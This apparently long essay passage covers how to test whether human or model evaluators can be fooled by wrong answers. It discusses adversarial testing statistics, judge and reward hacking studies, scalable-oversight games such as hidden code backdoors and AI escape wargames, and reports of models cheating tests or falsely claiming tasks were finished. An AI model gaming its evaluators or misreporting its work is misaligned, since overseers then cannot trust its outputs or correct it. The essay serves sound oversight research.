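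The result shows that a fairly weak system can find wrong answers that these evaluators accept about 35% of the time. It doesn't predict the rate that training will produce. A better adversary might reach 60%, and a policy that can get approval with correct answers might never learn to exploit these errors.

The interval is valid only if the 200 adversarial answers are independent. Suppose the adversary wrote five answers to each of 40 questions, and verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The sample then carries about as much information as 67 independent answers, and the interval widens to between 25% and 47%. Someone should also read the 70 successes. If 50 of them exploit the same evaluator error, one change to the instructions might fix most of the problem.

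Now suppose that evaluators had accepted only 28 of the adversary's 200 answers, or 14%. This would suggest that the adversary was weak, because it was trying to fool people and did no better than a model making honest mistakes. The result would therefore be poor evidence that the checker can resist attack.

### Why a failed attack proves less than a successful one

If evaluators accept a wrong answer, the tester needs no theory about the adversary to conclude that the evaluation process can accept that answer, whoever wrote it. The tester only has to rule out an error in the answer key and a momentary slip by the evaluators, for instance by showing the same answer to new evaluators.

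An attack may fail because the checker is good, or because the adversary conceded, repeated itself, misunderstood the task or lacked the skill. As a dishonest consultant, GPT-4 succeeded only 13% of the time, and it took a comparison with human consultants to show that this mostly reflected GPT-4's limitations as an adversary rather than the judges' ability.

The tester can easily spot some of these faults by counting concessions, checking that the adversary beats the baseline, and judging some of its work without knowing the correct answers. Khan and colleagues found this last check very instructive. It also helps to increase the adversary's effort in steps. If its success rate is still rising at the largest number of drafts, the test stopped too early.

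The most direct way to check whether the adversary is strong enough is to run it against a checker with a known flaw. For the median exercise, the tester could instruct a few reviewers to type their test numbers only in ascending order, without telling the adversary. A program that never sorts would then pass their tests. If the adversary sees the verdicts and still doesn't find such a program, it is too weak for its failures against ordinary reviewers to be evidence that those reviewers are hard to fool.

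*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* shows how this works in a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters receives six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it hits a bad one. The true score is the number of good words the program guesses before stopping. In place of human evaluators, short programs called overseers estimate this score. A "negligent" overseer ignores two of the four bad words, so it overrates clues that lead to them.

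The researchers then trained the model to win the overseer's approval, with or without an incentive to mislead it. The incentive rewarded the model for getting a higher score from the flawed overseer than from a flawless one, and had no effect when the two agreed. The negligent overseer was accurate 43% of the time without the incentive and 25% of the time with its strength set to 0.75. The true score dropped from 2.78 to 1.73 words, while the overseer's estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00.

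The researchers also tried two ways of helping the overseer. In one, which they call consultancy, the model lists the words its clue targets, and the overseer only decides whether the guesser will pick them all. In the other, a second model points out bad words that the guesser would pick first. The researchers also tested a different kind of adversary, a simple search that sampled eight clues and kept the one with the highest reward. The table gives the negligent overseer's accuracy without and with the incentive.

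| Help for the overseer | Trained model | Search over eight clues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% → 25% | 35% → 14% |
| List of target words | 71% → 67% | 34% → 12% |
| Critiques from a second model | 91% → 91% | 100% → 100% |

With the list of target words, the trained model made little progress. A tester who had used only that model as the adversary might have concluded that the list had mostly fixed the problem, although the overseer was still ignoring half of the bad words. The search found this flaw easily. It had an unfair advantage, since it could directly choose the highest-scoring target words for each clue, and the researchers suspect that it also exploited noise in the guessing program. But the same flaw was present when the trained model was the adversary.

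Gradually increasing the incentive shows how strong it must be for the adversary to lower the true score. In search runs against an overseer that ignored only one bad word, a strength of 0.375 cut the true score by about 0.65, while the overseer's estimate fell by only 0.05. With the list of target words, a drop of 0.3 required the worse overseer and double the strength.

The incentive can also backfire. A "lazy" overseer that skips two of the good words tends to underrate clues, so the model has little to gain by fooling it into a higher score. The trained model responded by giving worse clues, which brought the true score closer to the overseer's low estimate. The overseer's accuracy rose from 49% to 66%, which could be mistaken for better oversight if clue quality were not also measured.

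The success of the critiques is less impressive than it looks. By the study's own account, its code determines which kind of help covers which flaw. A reader commented that a critique in this game can never be too persuasive, whereas a real critic can raise compelling objections to a true claim. Critiques also did not help a "biased" overseer, which looked at every bad word but underestimated how similar two of them were to the clue. With that overseer, the incentive reduced accuracy from 72% to 65%.

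If the adversary finds a flaw that testers planted in an evaluator, this shows only that it can find flaws of that kind. An adversary that notices a skipped test may never discover that reviewers trust code with tidy comments. Testers should plant several flaws, from obvious to subtle, that resemble the errors they suspect in the real evaluators. If the adversary finds the obvious flaws but misses the subtle ones, its failure against the real evaluator is evidence that no obvious flaw remains. Statistics can put an upper limit on the remaining error rate, but it is harder to say whether a stronger model would also fail.

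## What a passed test proves when attempts are repeated

Suppose an adversary submits 300 wrong answers and the evaluators reject every one. This result puts an upper limit on how often the evaluators accept such answers. But the limit gives little assurance about a policy that is no more skilled than the adversary and differs only in making a million attempts, because even a low acceptance rate could let many wrong answers through.

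### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the chance that the checker accepts any one of the adversary's wrong answers. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. A checker that accepted 5% of such answers would have almost no chance of rejecting 300 in a row, whereas one that accepted 0.1% would do so 74% of the time. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

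$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 300 attempts, the bound is 1%. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

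The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate could be zero or 0.9%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a clean result is weaker evidence when the feared error is rare. After 520 clean trials, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests, the odds shift by a factor of 14 towards a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1%, but by a factor of only 1.3 towards 0.05% rather than 0.1%. Kaur writes about harmful model outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to evaluators who accept wrong answers.

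### From one attempt to a million

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 5 in 100 million | 0.0005% | 0.05% | 5% |

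To keep the chance of any success in a million attempts below 5%, the success rate per attempt, $p$, has to be under about 5 in 100 million. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low takes about 58 million attempts without a success. At ten minutes per verdict, the time Wen and colleagues gave their programmers, that is nearly 10 million hours of work, or about 4,900 people judging programs full-time for a year. No human study will be that large. At any scale, the test needs about 58 times as many attempts as the later use, so 300 attempts without a success are enough to keep the risk below 5% for only about five more.

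This calculation assumes the worst rate that the test left open, so it may look too pessimistic. A less pessimistic one treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely before the test. After $n$ clean attempts, the chance of at least one success in the next $k$ is then $k/(n+k+1)$. After 300 clean attempts, that gives about a 50% chance of a success in the next 300. Reducing the chance to 5% over the next million attempts still takes 19 million clean ones. Someone with strong independent reasons to think the rate is zero could accept fewer, but most of their confidence would then come from those reasons, not the test.

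### When questions differ

Both formulas assume independent attempts with the same chance of success, but real attempts come in clusters. Suppose the 300 answers were ten to each of 30 questions. If evaluators gave the same verdict on all ten answers to each question, the test would amount to 30 attempts, and the upper bound would be 9.5% instead of 1%. If the correlation between verdicts on the same question were 0.5, the bound would be about 3.4% under the beta-binomial, a standard model in which the success rate varies from question to question.

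Variation between questions also affects the results of repeated attempts. If the adversary succeeds 2% of the time on half of the questions and never on the other half, its average success rate is 1%, but putting that average into the formula gives the wrong answer for repeated attempts on the same question.

| Attempts per question | Formula with the average rate | Share of questions with at least one success |
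|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 500 | 99% | 50% |

The correct method is to calculate $1-(1-p_i)^k$ for each question $i$ and then take the average, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) do in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The result is never higher than the one from the average rate, but it applies only to repeated attempts on the same questions. If the policy makes each of its million attempts on a new question drawn at random, the average rate is the right one to use, and with a 1% rate, at least one success is practically certain.

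Success rates rarely fall into two groups. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines language models that make repeated attempts at mathematics problems, and testers who try to get harmful answers out of a model by sending it many randomly altered versions of the same request. On any single problem or request, the chance of continued failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average chance across all of them often falls much more slowly, as a power law, because a few have success rates very close to zero. For example, suppose success rates across a set of questions average 1% and follow a particular beta distribution, in which the share of questions with no success after $k$ attempts is $99/(99+k)$. That share is 50% after 100 attempts, 9% after 1,000 and 1% after 10,000. If every question had a success rate of exactly 1%, the share would be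 only 0.004% after 1,000 attempts. So a test that stops when new successes become scarce may stop long before the adversary has run out of questions on which it could succeed.

Kazdan and colleagues fit such a distribution to a limited number of attempts and use it to predict the results of many more. Using 10,000 attempts in total, they predicted the results measured with 10,000 attempts per problem more accurately than earlier methods did. They also recommend making extra attempts at the hardest problems, because success rates near zero determine the results in the long run.

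The more serious danger is an adversary that chooses its questions. Even if it made one attempt on each of 300 random questions and failed every time, evaluators could still accept the wrong answer every time on 1% of questions. Sorting exercises might be such a group, if reviewers test the code only on lists that are already in order. A policy that learned to steer towards those questions, or was given a batch of them in training, would succeed on them every time.

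Testers need to ask many questions and repeat some of them many times. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave several models about 90 safety-related prompts, first three times each and then many more times. Models with similar scores at three attempts per prompt could have substantially different failure rates when the prompts were repeated many more times.

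### Forecasting from the nearest misses

Even when every attack in a test fails, the results can show how close the attacks came. One wrong answer might have convinced no evaluators, and another one in a hundred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such near misses to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. They measured the probability that a language model would produce a harmful output in response to each request for dangerous information, even if it nearly always refused.

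Their method converts each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. It then assumes that among the highest scores, the share $S$ of requests above a given score follows a straight line:

$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$

The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extended the line to larger numbers of requests. On that line, $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose a checker has a 0.1% chance of accepting the most convincing wrong answer in 100 and a 1% chance of accepting the most convincing in 1,000. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The method predicts a 4.6% chance for the most convincing in 10,000 and 13% for the most convincing in 100,000.

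Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single riskiest request, across a range of test sizes, 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. But Jones and colleagues' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was below two percentage points, so these misses mostly concerned tiny probabilities, but those are the ones that matter to someone worried about a one-in-a-million event.

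The forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that nobody adapts to the model's responses. They also extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude, because Jones and colleagues needed to check them against real data.

Later tests have had mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts from a related method, which used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. This test was easy because the set consisted of 309 requests in 25 paraphrases each, so a random split would almost always put paraphrases of the same request on both sides.

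Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the original method on real user messages marked as toxic, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested. They write that a forecast can fail in two ways: the highest scores may not continue in a straight line, or the test may lack a rare kind of prompt that turns out to be the riskiest. In one of their constructed examples, 0.32% of prompts were dangerous, so a test of 44 prompts would usually contain none of them, while a deployment of 891 would usually contain at least one. Fitting the line more carefully would not solve this second problem, because the line describes only the kinds of prompt that were in the test.

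This second failure seems likely for evaluators, who make systematic errors on particular kinds of wrong answer. Measurement is also harder with people. Testers can often read a model's probability of giving a certain response directly from its output, but they need at least hundreds of evaluators per answer to tell a 0.1% acceptance rate from a 1% one. Evaluators' stated confidence might serve as a score that needs fewer evaluators, if testers first checked that it matches how often they actually accept answers. Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to retrain the model until its failures are easier to forecast, which is not an option for human evaluators.

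*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a rare failure occurs without extrapolating. The method repeatedly shifts the sampling budget to partly written outputs that look more likely to end in the failure, then corrects the estimate for this. That could greatly reduce the compute needed to test a model judge. It saves less work with human judges, who still have to give a verdict on each finished answer.

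### Adversaries that learn from the verdicts

So far, we have assumed that each attempt ignores the ones before it. An adversary that sees the checker's verdicts can do much better, depending on how informative they are. For example, if the checker accepts a wrong answer only when it has the right combination of 20 yes-or-no features, blind guessing succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the checker only accepts or rejects, the adversary learns almost nothing until its first success. But if the checker gives a mark that rises a little with each correct feature, the adversary can change one feature at a time, keep the changes that raise the mark, and succeed after about 20 attempts. A reward model gives graded scores, so a policy in training gets this more informative kind of feedback.

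Even acceptance alone is useful to a policy after the first success, because training makes accepted outputs more likely. Suppose a trick appears and succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. A million blind attempts, in which the policy learns nothing from earlier ones, would produce about ten successes. If each success instead doubled the chance of the next, the first would still take 100,000 attempts on average, but the trick would be in nearly every output after about 200,000 attempts in total. The formula for blind repetition therefore describes training only until the first success. The doubling is only an illustration, but it shows why the chance of a first success matters.

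When an adversary learns from each attempt, the rule of three has to count whole campaigns as trials. Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the results of the last, has run one trial. Another trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information. By this count, one failed campaign of 300 attempts leaves an upper bound of 95% on the chance that the next campaign succeeds. Ten failed campaigns lower the bound to 26%, and it takes 59 failed campaigns to bring it below 5%.

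Campaigns are nonetheless worth running if they separate good checkers from bad ones. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. Passing about 4,400 one-off prompts would cut the odds as much if an unsafe system failed 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one failed 0.05%. But if the procedure also succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, one failed campaign cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Testers therefore need both success rates to interpret a campaign's result. For a checker, they can estimate the rate against unsafe systems by planting flaws, but they can estimate the rate against acceptable systems only with a checker they already have good reason to trust.

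### When the checker fits the test

Developers also learn from a test's verdicts when they read the failures, rewrite the evaluators' instructions and run the test again. After a few rounds, the checker may pass because it now suits these particular questions or because the evaluators remember them.

*The reusable holdout*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, uses a simulation to show how misleading a reused test can be. An analyst tried to predict labels set by coin flips from 10,000 irrelevant variables. The analyst kept variables that seemed to correlate with the labels in both the training data and a separate test set of 10,000 examples, built a classifier from up to 500 of them, and scored it on the same test set. The measured accuracy was over 63%, although no classifier could really do better than 50%. Hardt (2015), in a blog post with the same title, describes the same problem in machine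 learning competitions, where teams' scores on a public leaderboard can keep rising after their models have stopped improving.

Dwork and colleagues' solution is to let the analyst query the test set only through a program. If a result on the training data roughly matches the test result, the program just confirms it. Otherwise, it gives the test result with random noise added. The number of questions it can answer reliably grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the number of mismatches grows no faster than the square of that size. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of reliable answers under ordinary reuse grows only in proportion to the size of the test set.

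Few tests of human evaluators are large enough to need that machinery, but its idea of releasing little information is easy to apply. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if earlier results contain $k$ bits of information, the chance of a misleading result on the next test grows by a factor of at most $2^k$. Suppose a developer has received ten yes-or-no answers about a set of questions while revising the checker. There are 1,024 possible sequences of answers, so the allowed chance of a false pass has to shrink from 5% to 0.005%. Bounding the false positive rate at 1% then takes about 990 clean attempts instead of 300. A full list of verdicts on 300 questions can contain 300 bits, which is enough to make the guarantee useless.

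It is sensible to keep two sets of questions, a working set and a sealed set. The developer can read every failure on the working set and revise the checker as often as necessary. Someone else tests the checker on the sealed set with new evaluators and reports only whether it passed. Once anyone reads the individual failures from the sealed set, those questions move to the working set.

### Cheap errors and costly ones

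Nobody can test whether a system will get through a million attempts without a mistake, but many uses don't require that. Paul Christiano's essay *low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In such a situation, retraining corrects a new kind of mistake before it does much harm.

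Christiano makes this precise with a bound on total loss, compared with a system that does what people want. The aim is to keep that loss within a constant multiple of $\rho k\sqrt{T}$, where $\rho$ is the largest loss one decision can cause, $k$ is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and $T$ is the total number of decisions. Four times as many decisions would then double the bound on total loss and halve the bound on average loss per decision. Such a bound can be proved for simple learning problems, and Christiano expects something similar for neural networks, on less formal grounds.

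For a checker in such a setting, the rate of accepted errors matters more than whether one ever occurs. If 300 attempts with no accepted errors put the rate below 1%, and the policy makes 10,000 attempts between corrections, the developer should expect at most about 100 accepted errors between corrections. That may be tolerable for students' practice programs. The developer has to keep measuring the rate, because it can rise as the policy learns.

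Christiano's argument assumes that the training objective measures quality correctly, and human approval doesn't always do that. If evaluators accept programs that never sort, retraining on more of their verdicts will reinforce the error, however little harm each instance does. An accepted error is correctable only if somebody later discovers it, for example when a student runs the program on an unsorted list. Christiano also warns that things can go badly wrong in "a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

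Other errors do serious harm the first time. If a reviewer approves code that exposes a hospital's patient records, no later retraining will make them private again. Kaur shows how the required test grows with the harm. If relying on an unsafe system is a hundred times as harmful as a needless delay, and the tester starts with even odds, ruling out a 1% failure rate in favour of 0.5% takes 915 clean trials. Doing the same for 0.01% and 0.005% takes about 92,000. When the failures that matter are even rarer, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for bigger tests and state what other evidence they are relying on. That seems right for human checkers too, and they reach the point where bigger tests are impractical much sooner, because each trial takes minutes of somebody's time.

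### How to state the result

The statement "the adversary never succeeded" is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Kaur reviewed nine public safety reports on leading AI models and found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. The report on Anthropic's Claude 2 gives four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the testers sampled five responses to each prompt. The rate per prompt is about 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. The report doesn't give enough information to calculate the rate per response, which is the one that affects users.

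A report on a checker should give the upper bound together with the number and unit of attempts, the feedback the adversary received, and the population from which the questions came. It should also state how often the developer had already used those questions. For the 300 rejected answers, a complete statement might read:

> Evaluators accepted none of 300 wrong answers, one for each of 300 questions drawn at random from introductory programming exercises. The adversary saw no verdicts during the test, and the developer had not used these questions before. The 95% upper bound on the chance that evaluators accept a wrong answer is 1% per attempt, for randomly chosen questions of this kind and an adversary without feedback.

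If the adversary had seen the verdicts and submitted the same 300 rejected answers in ten separate campaigns of 30, the last sentence would instead be "The 95% upper bound is 26% per campaign of 30 attempts."

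## Whether a pass carries over to a more capable model

When an adversary's attacks all fail, the result puts an upper bound on how often the checker is likely to accept that adversary's wrong answers. A more capable model may write other kinds of wrong answers, which the checker could accept far more often, even if the model makes no more attempts than the adversary did.

A weak adversary in the median exercise might know only one trick, leaving out the sorting. A reviewer who always tries an unsorted list will reject its programs every time, whether it submits 300 or 58 million. A stronger adversary might write a program that sorts the list but discards repeated values first. This program returns the correct median for 3, 1, 2, but for 1, 1, 1, 5, 9 it returns 5 instead of 1. The weak adversary never wrote a program like this, so its failures don't show whether the reviewer would catch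 one.

If a share $s$ of the stronger adversary's wrong answers are of new kinds, then

$\text{false positive rate} = (1-s)\,p_{\text{familiar}} + s\,p_{\text{new}}$

Tests with the weak adversary put an upper bound only on $p_{\text{familiar}}$. If that bound is 1% and a fifth of the wrong answers are new, the false positive rate could be as high as 20.8%. Ten times as many clean attempts would lower the maximum only to 20.1%.

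### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and then had each model judge solutions by all 15. The judges had no answer key, and the solvers had not been trained against them. On mathematics, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3 32B. The comparison includes only problems that every model got wrong at least once, so both solvers' errors cover the same problems. The judge and the stronger solver come from the same developer, which may explain part of the difference, but the trend was similar for nearly all the judges and in all three subjects.

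This may be because weak models' solutions contained contradictions or obvious slips, while strong models made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports the same pattern on difficult open-ended mathematics. Three model judges found errors by Claude Sonnet 4 more easily than errors by the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. As a judge, Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything correct and missed the stronger models' errors.

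A checker's false positive rate can rise even as it accepts fewer wrong answers. Suppose a model makes 40 errors in 100 answers, 30 obvious and 10 subtle, and the checker accepts 10% of the obvious errors and 90% of the subtle ones. It accepts 12 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 30%. If a better model makes only the 10 subtle errors, the checker accepts nine of them, a false positive rate of 90%. This could reconcile Zhou and colleagues' result with *SpecBench*, in which stronger coding models hacked their tests less, although even the strongest still did so sometimes. A tester should report both the false positive rate, which measures the checker's weakness, and the number of accepted errors, which measures the damage on today's tasks.

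Some abilities may also appear suddenly. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that, in its test environment, visible reward hacking appeared only in models large enough to show some understanding of the evaluator when researchers probed them directly. If an adversary is below such a size threshold, its failure to exploit the evaluator doesn't predict what a slightly larger model would do.

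### Predicting oversight from general capability

If skill at fooling a checker grows smoothly with general capability, a tester could measure it on existing models and extend the line. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried this with 14 language models and Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. In each of four games, a model got one rating as the overseer, $E_G$, and another as the adversary trying to defeat oversight, $E_H$. The overseer's chance of winning is

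$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points below the adversary wins one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then related each game rating to general capability $g$, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena. They expected three phases. Below some level $g_1$, a model cannot play the game at all, so small gains in capability make no difference. Between $g_1$ and a higher level $g_2$, its rating is linear in $g$, with $E(g) = E_1 + \alpha(g - g_1)$, where $\alpha$ measures how much general capability helps in that role. Above $g_2$, it plays perfectly. They found all three phases in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy.

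| Game | What the overseer has to do | Effect of higher general capability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is a hidden killer | Helps both sides, the overseer more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models have argued | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a deliberately hidden fault in a program | Helps both sides, the adversary more | 10.0% |
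| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Helps the overseer, not the adversary | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who guesses at random would succeed in half of all debates. The rate is far higher than in the other games, but guessing almost never succeeds in those.

The success rates also assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' chances of success and choose the number of steps that gives the highest product. An example is a 400-point gap in a game where a point of general capability is worth a point in either role. If the two roles are equally easy, one step succeeds 9% of the time, while two 200-point steps each succeed 24% of the time, so both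 succeed 6% of the time. If the game favours the overseer by 400 points, one step succeeds 50% of the time, while two steps each succeed 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. Intermediate steps therefore help only in games that already favour the overseer.

No two of the 14 models were 400 points apart. Their general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so an adversary 400 points above even the weakest overseer would be 126 points above the strongest model tested. The predictions assume that the fitted lines continue, that neither side reaches a plateau, and that success at one step doesn't depend on the others. General capability is also hard to measure, because Chatbot Arena ratings come from visitors' votes and a model can raise its rating by pleasing people. This makes the ratings a poor measure for a study of whether overseers can resist a model that tries to please them.

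Backdoor Code shows how extending a straight-line trend can mislead. To win, the adversary needed a backdoor that worked and an overseer who missed it. Stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, but overseers were no more likely to miss a working backdoor when a stronger model had written it. The adversaries' ratings rose because they got better at programming, and that improvement must end once nearly all their backdoors work. The 10% estimate may therefore understate how often overseers would catch more capable models. It may also overstate this, because models wrote these backdoors on request, and Engels and colleagues say that many would be obvious to a person. Zhou and colleagues found that the mistakes models made while trying to be right did get harder to catch as models became more capable.

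### The capability gap or the judge's own accuracy

In Engels and colleagues' framework, oversight depends on the gap in capability between the policy and the judge. On this gap account, a pass loses value whenever the policy improves and the judge doesn't. On the alternative judge account, oversight depends on how well the judge tells right from wrong, so a good judge should hold up against a range of policies. Much of the evidence fits both accounts. For example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that policies learned to exploit a weaker judge sooner. Either account could explain this, because a weaker judge is both less accurate and further behind the policy.

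Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by pairing each policy with different judges. Two small Qwen policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, learned to solve school mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. Their reward came from a model judge, fixed throughout each run, that saw the problem and the solution but no answer key. Each of the 12 pairings was repeated two to four times.

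Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. A judge that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. During training, Wang tracked how far each judge's false positive rate had moved towards 100%. In the table, a judge is "half fooled" once that rate has risen halfway from its starting value to 100%.

| Policy and judge, in billions of parameters | Size of judge relative to policy | Judge's AUC | Steps until half fooled | False positive rate, steps 101–150 |
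|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 3 | 6.3 times | 0.84 | 26 | 86% |
| 1.5 and 7 | 4.9 times | 0.87 | 90 | 54% |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 3.1 times | 0.74 | 19 | 99% |
| 1.5 and 3 | 2.0 times | 0.81 | 37 | 78% |

Wang had planned two of these comparisons in advance, one between the top two rows and one between the bottom two. In each pair, the judge's lead over the policy was larger in the upper row, so the gap account predicts that fooling the judge should take at least as long there. Instead, the policy in the upper row fooled the judge 3.5 times sooner in the top pair and about twice as soon in the bottom pair.

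Judges with a higher AUC tended to be deceived less. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and how far the false positive rate had risen late in training was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. For the gap, the correlation was −0.30, with an interval that included zero. These results don't establish that AUC is the better predictor, because Wang calculated the gap from the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy, and with only two policies the two measures are nearly the same. Wang also acknowledges that the difference between the correlations could be zero.

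Most of the judges were also stronger than the policies, whereas the main concern is judges that are weaker. Only one judge was smaller than its policy (0.6 billion parameters against 1.5 billion), and it solved 58.5% of the test problems, compared with the policy's 61%. The policy fooled this judge about as thoroughly as it fooled a larger one with a similar AUC, but both judges ended up accepting almost everything, so a difference between them would have been hard to detect.

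A developer with a fixed group of evaluators cares most about what happens when the same judge faces a stronger policy. Wang's results on this are mixed. The larger policy had half fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge after 90 steps, compared with 192 for the smaller one, but both reached the 30% mark at about the same time. Against the 3-billion Qwen judge, the larger policy reached that mark slightly later. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found a clearer effect with larger policies and a judge that reasons before answering. The quality of an 8-billion policy peaked around step 130 and then declined, while a 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and two smaller ones near the end of training. The 8-billion policy also reached the highest peak, but its training needed to stop sooner. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no difference between their two policy sizes.

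So the gap account survives only in a weaker form. The capability gap between the policy and the checker does not by itself predict how quickly the checker will fail, and neither does the checker's size. In Wang's runs, three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from different developers ended up 37%, 67% and 85% of the way to accepting every wrong answer. A small OLMo judge did worse still. It went from accepting 62% of the policy's answers to held-out problems to accepting 100%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Whichever account is correct, it makes sense to measure how well a checker tells right answers from wrong ones before training starts. But Wang's experiment does not justify skipping the retest when the policy overtakes the checker.

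### Which errors survive review

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at AISI, gives several reasons to expect that stronger models' errors will be harder for people to catch. It discusses a plan in which AI agents research the safety of their successors and people review the results. Much of this research has no clear standard of correctness, and people make systematic errors when judging it. The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and some parts of the argument are better supported than others.

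The paper's central point, that training on approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, follows from the earlier arithmetic of search. Training had this effect on model judges in Wang's experiments, and a smaller effect on people in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. The paper also suggests that continued training could make errors increasingly hard to spot. That claim has less support, because the false positive rate of Wang's best judge levelled off at around half, though the run was short.

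The pressure should be greatest when a model cannot succeed honestly. The paper cites AI companies' evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. The paper also notes that many such errors are still easy to catch.

The paper also warns of alien mistakes, which are unlike the errors people make and which reviewers might overlook even if they are easy to correct. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming. The evidence so far is mostly of familiar mistakes. The answers that fooled Wang's judges were fluent solutions with a wrong set-up or a slip in arithmetic, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both people and models have the most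 trouble noticing a missing step in an argument, and less trouble noticing contradictions or invented facts.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasts of three models with those of people on the prediction site Metaculus. The models' biases varied across five subject areas in much the same way as people's had before ChatGPT was released, which suggests that the models had picked up human biases from their training data. But five areas is a very small sample, and the resemblance disappeared in a smaller set of later questions. All three models also forecast worse than the human crowd, so their errors reveal little about those of a model that forecasts better than people. A tester can reasonably start with the mistakes people make, but should not assume that a stronger model will make only those.

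The claim that AI errors are correlated has much better support. In Spiro's data, the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 reported for human forecasters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as capability rises, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the most overlap among accurate models and models from the same developer. This matters when an AI assistant helps the evaluator, because an assistant that makes the same mistake as the policy will confirm that mistake to the evaluator.

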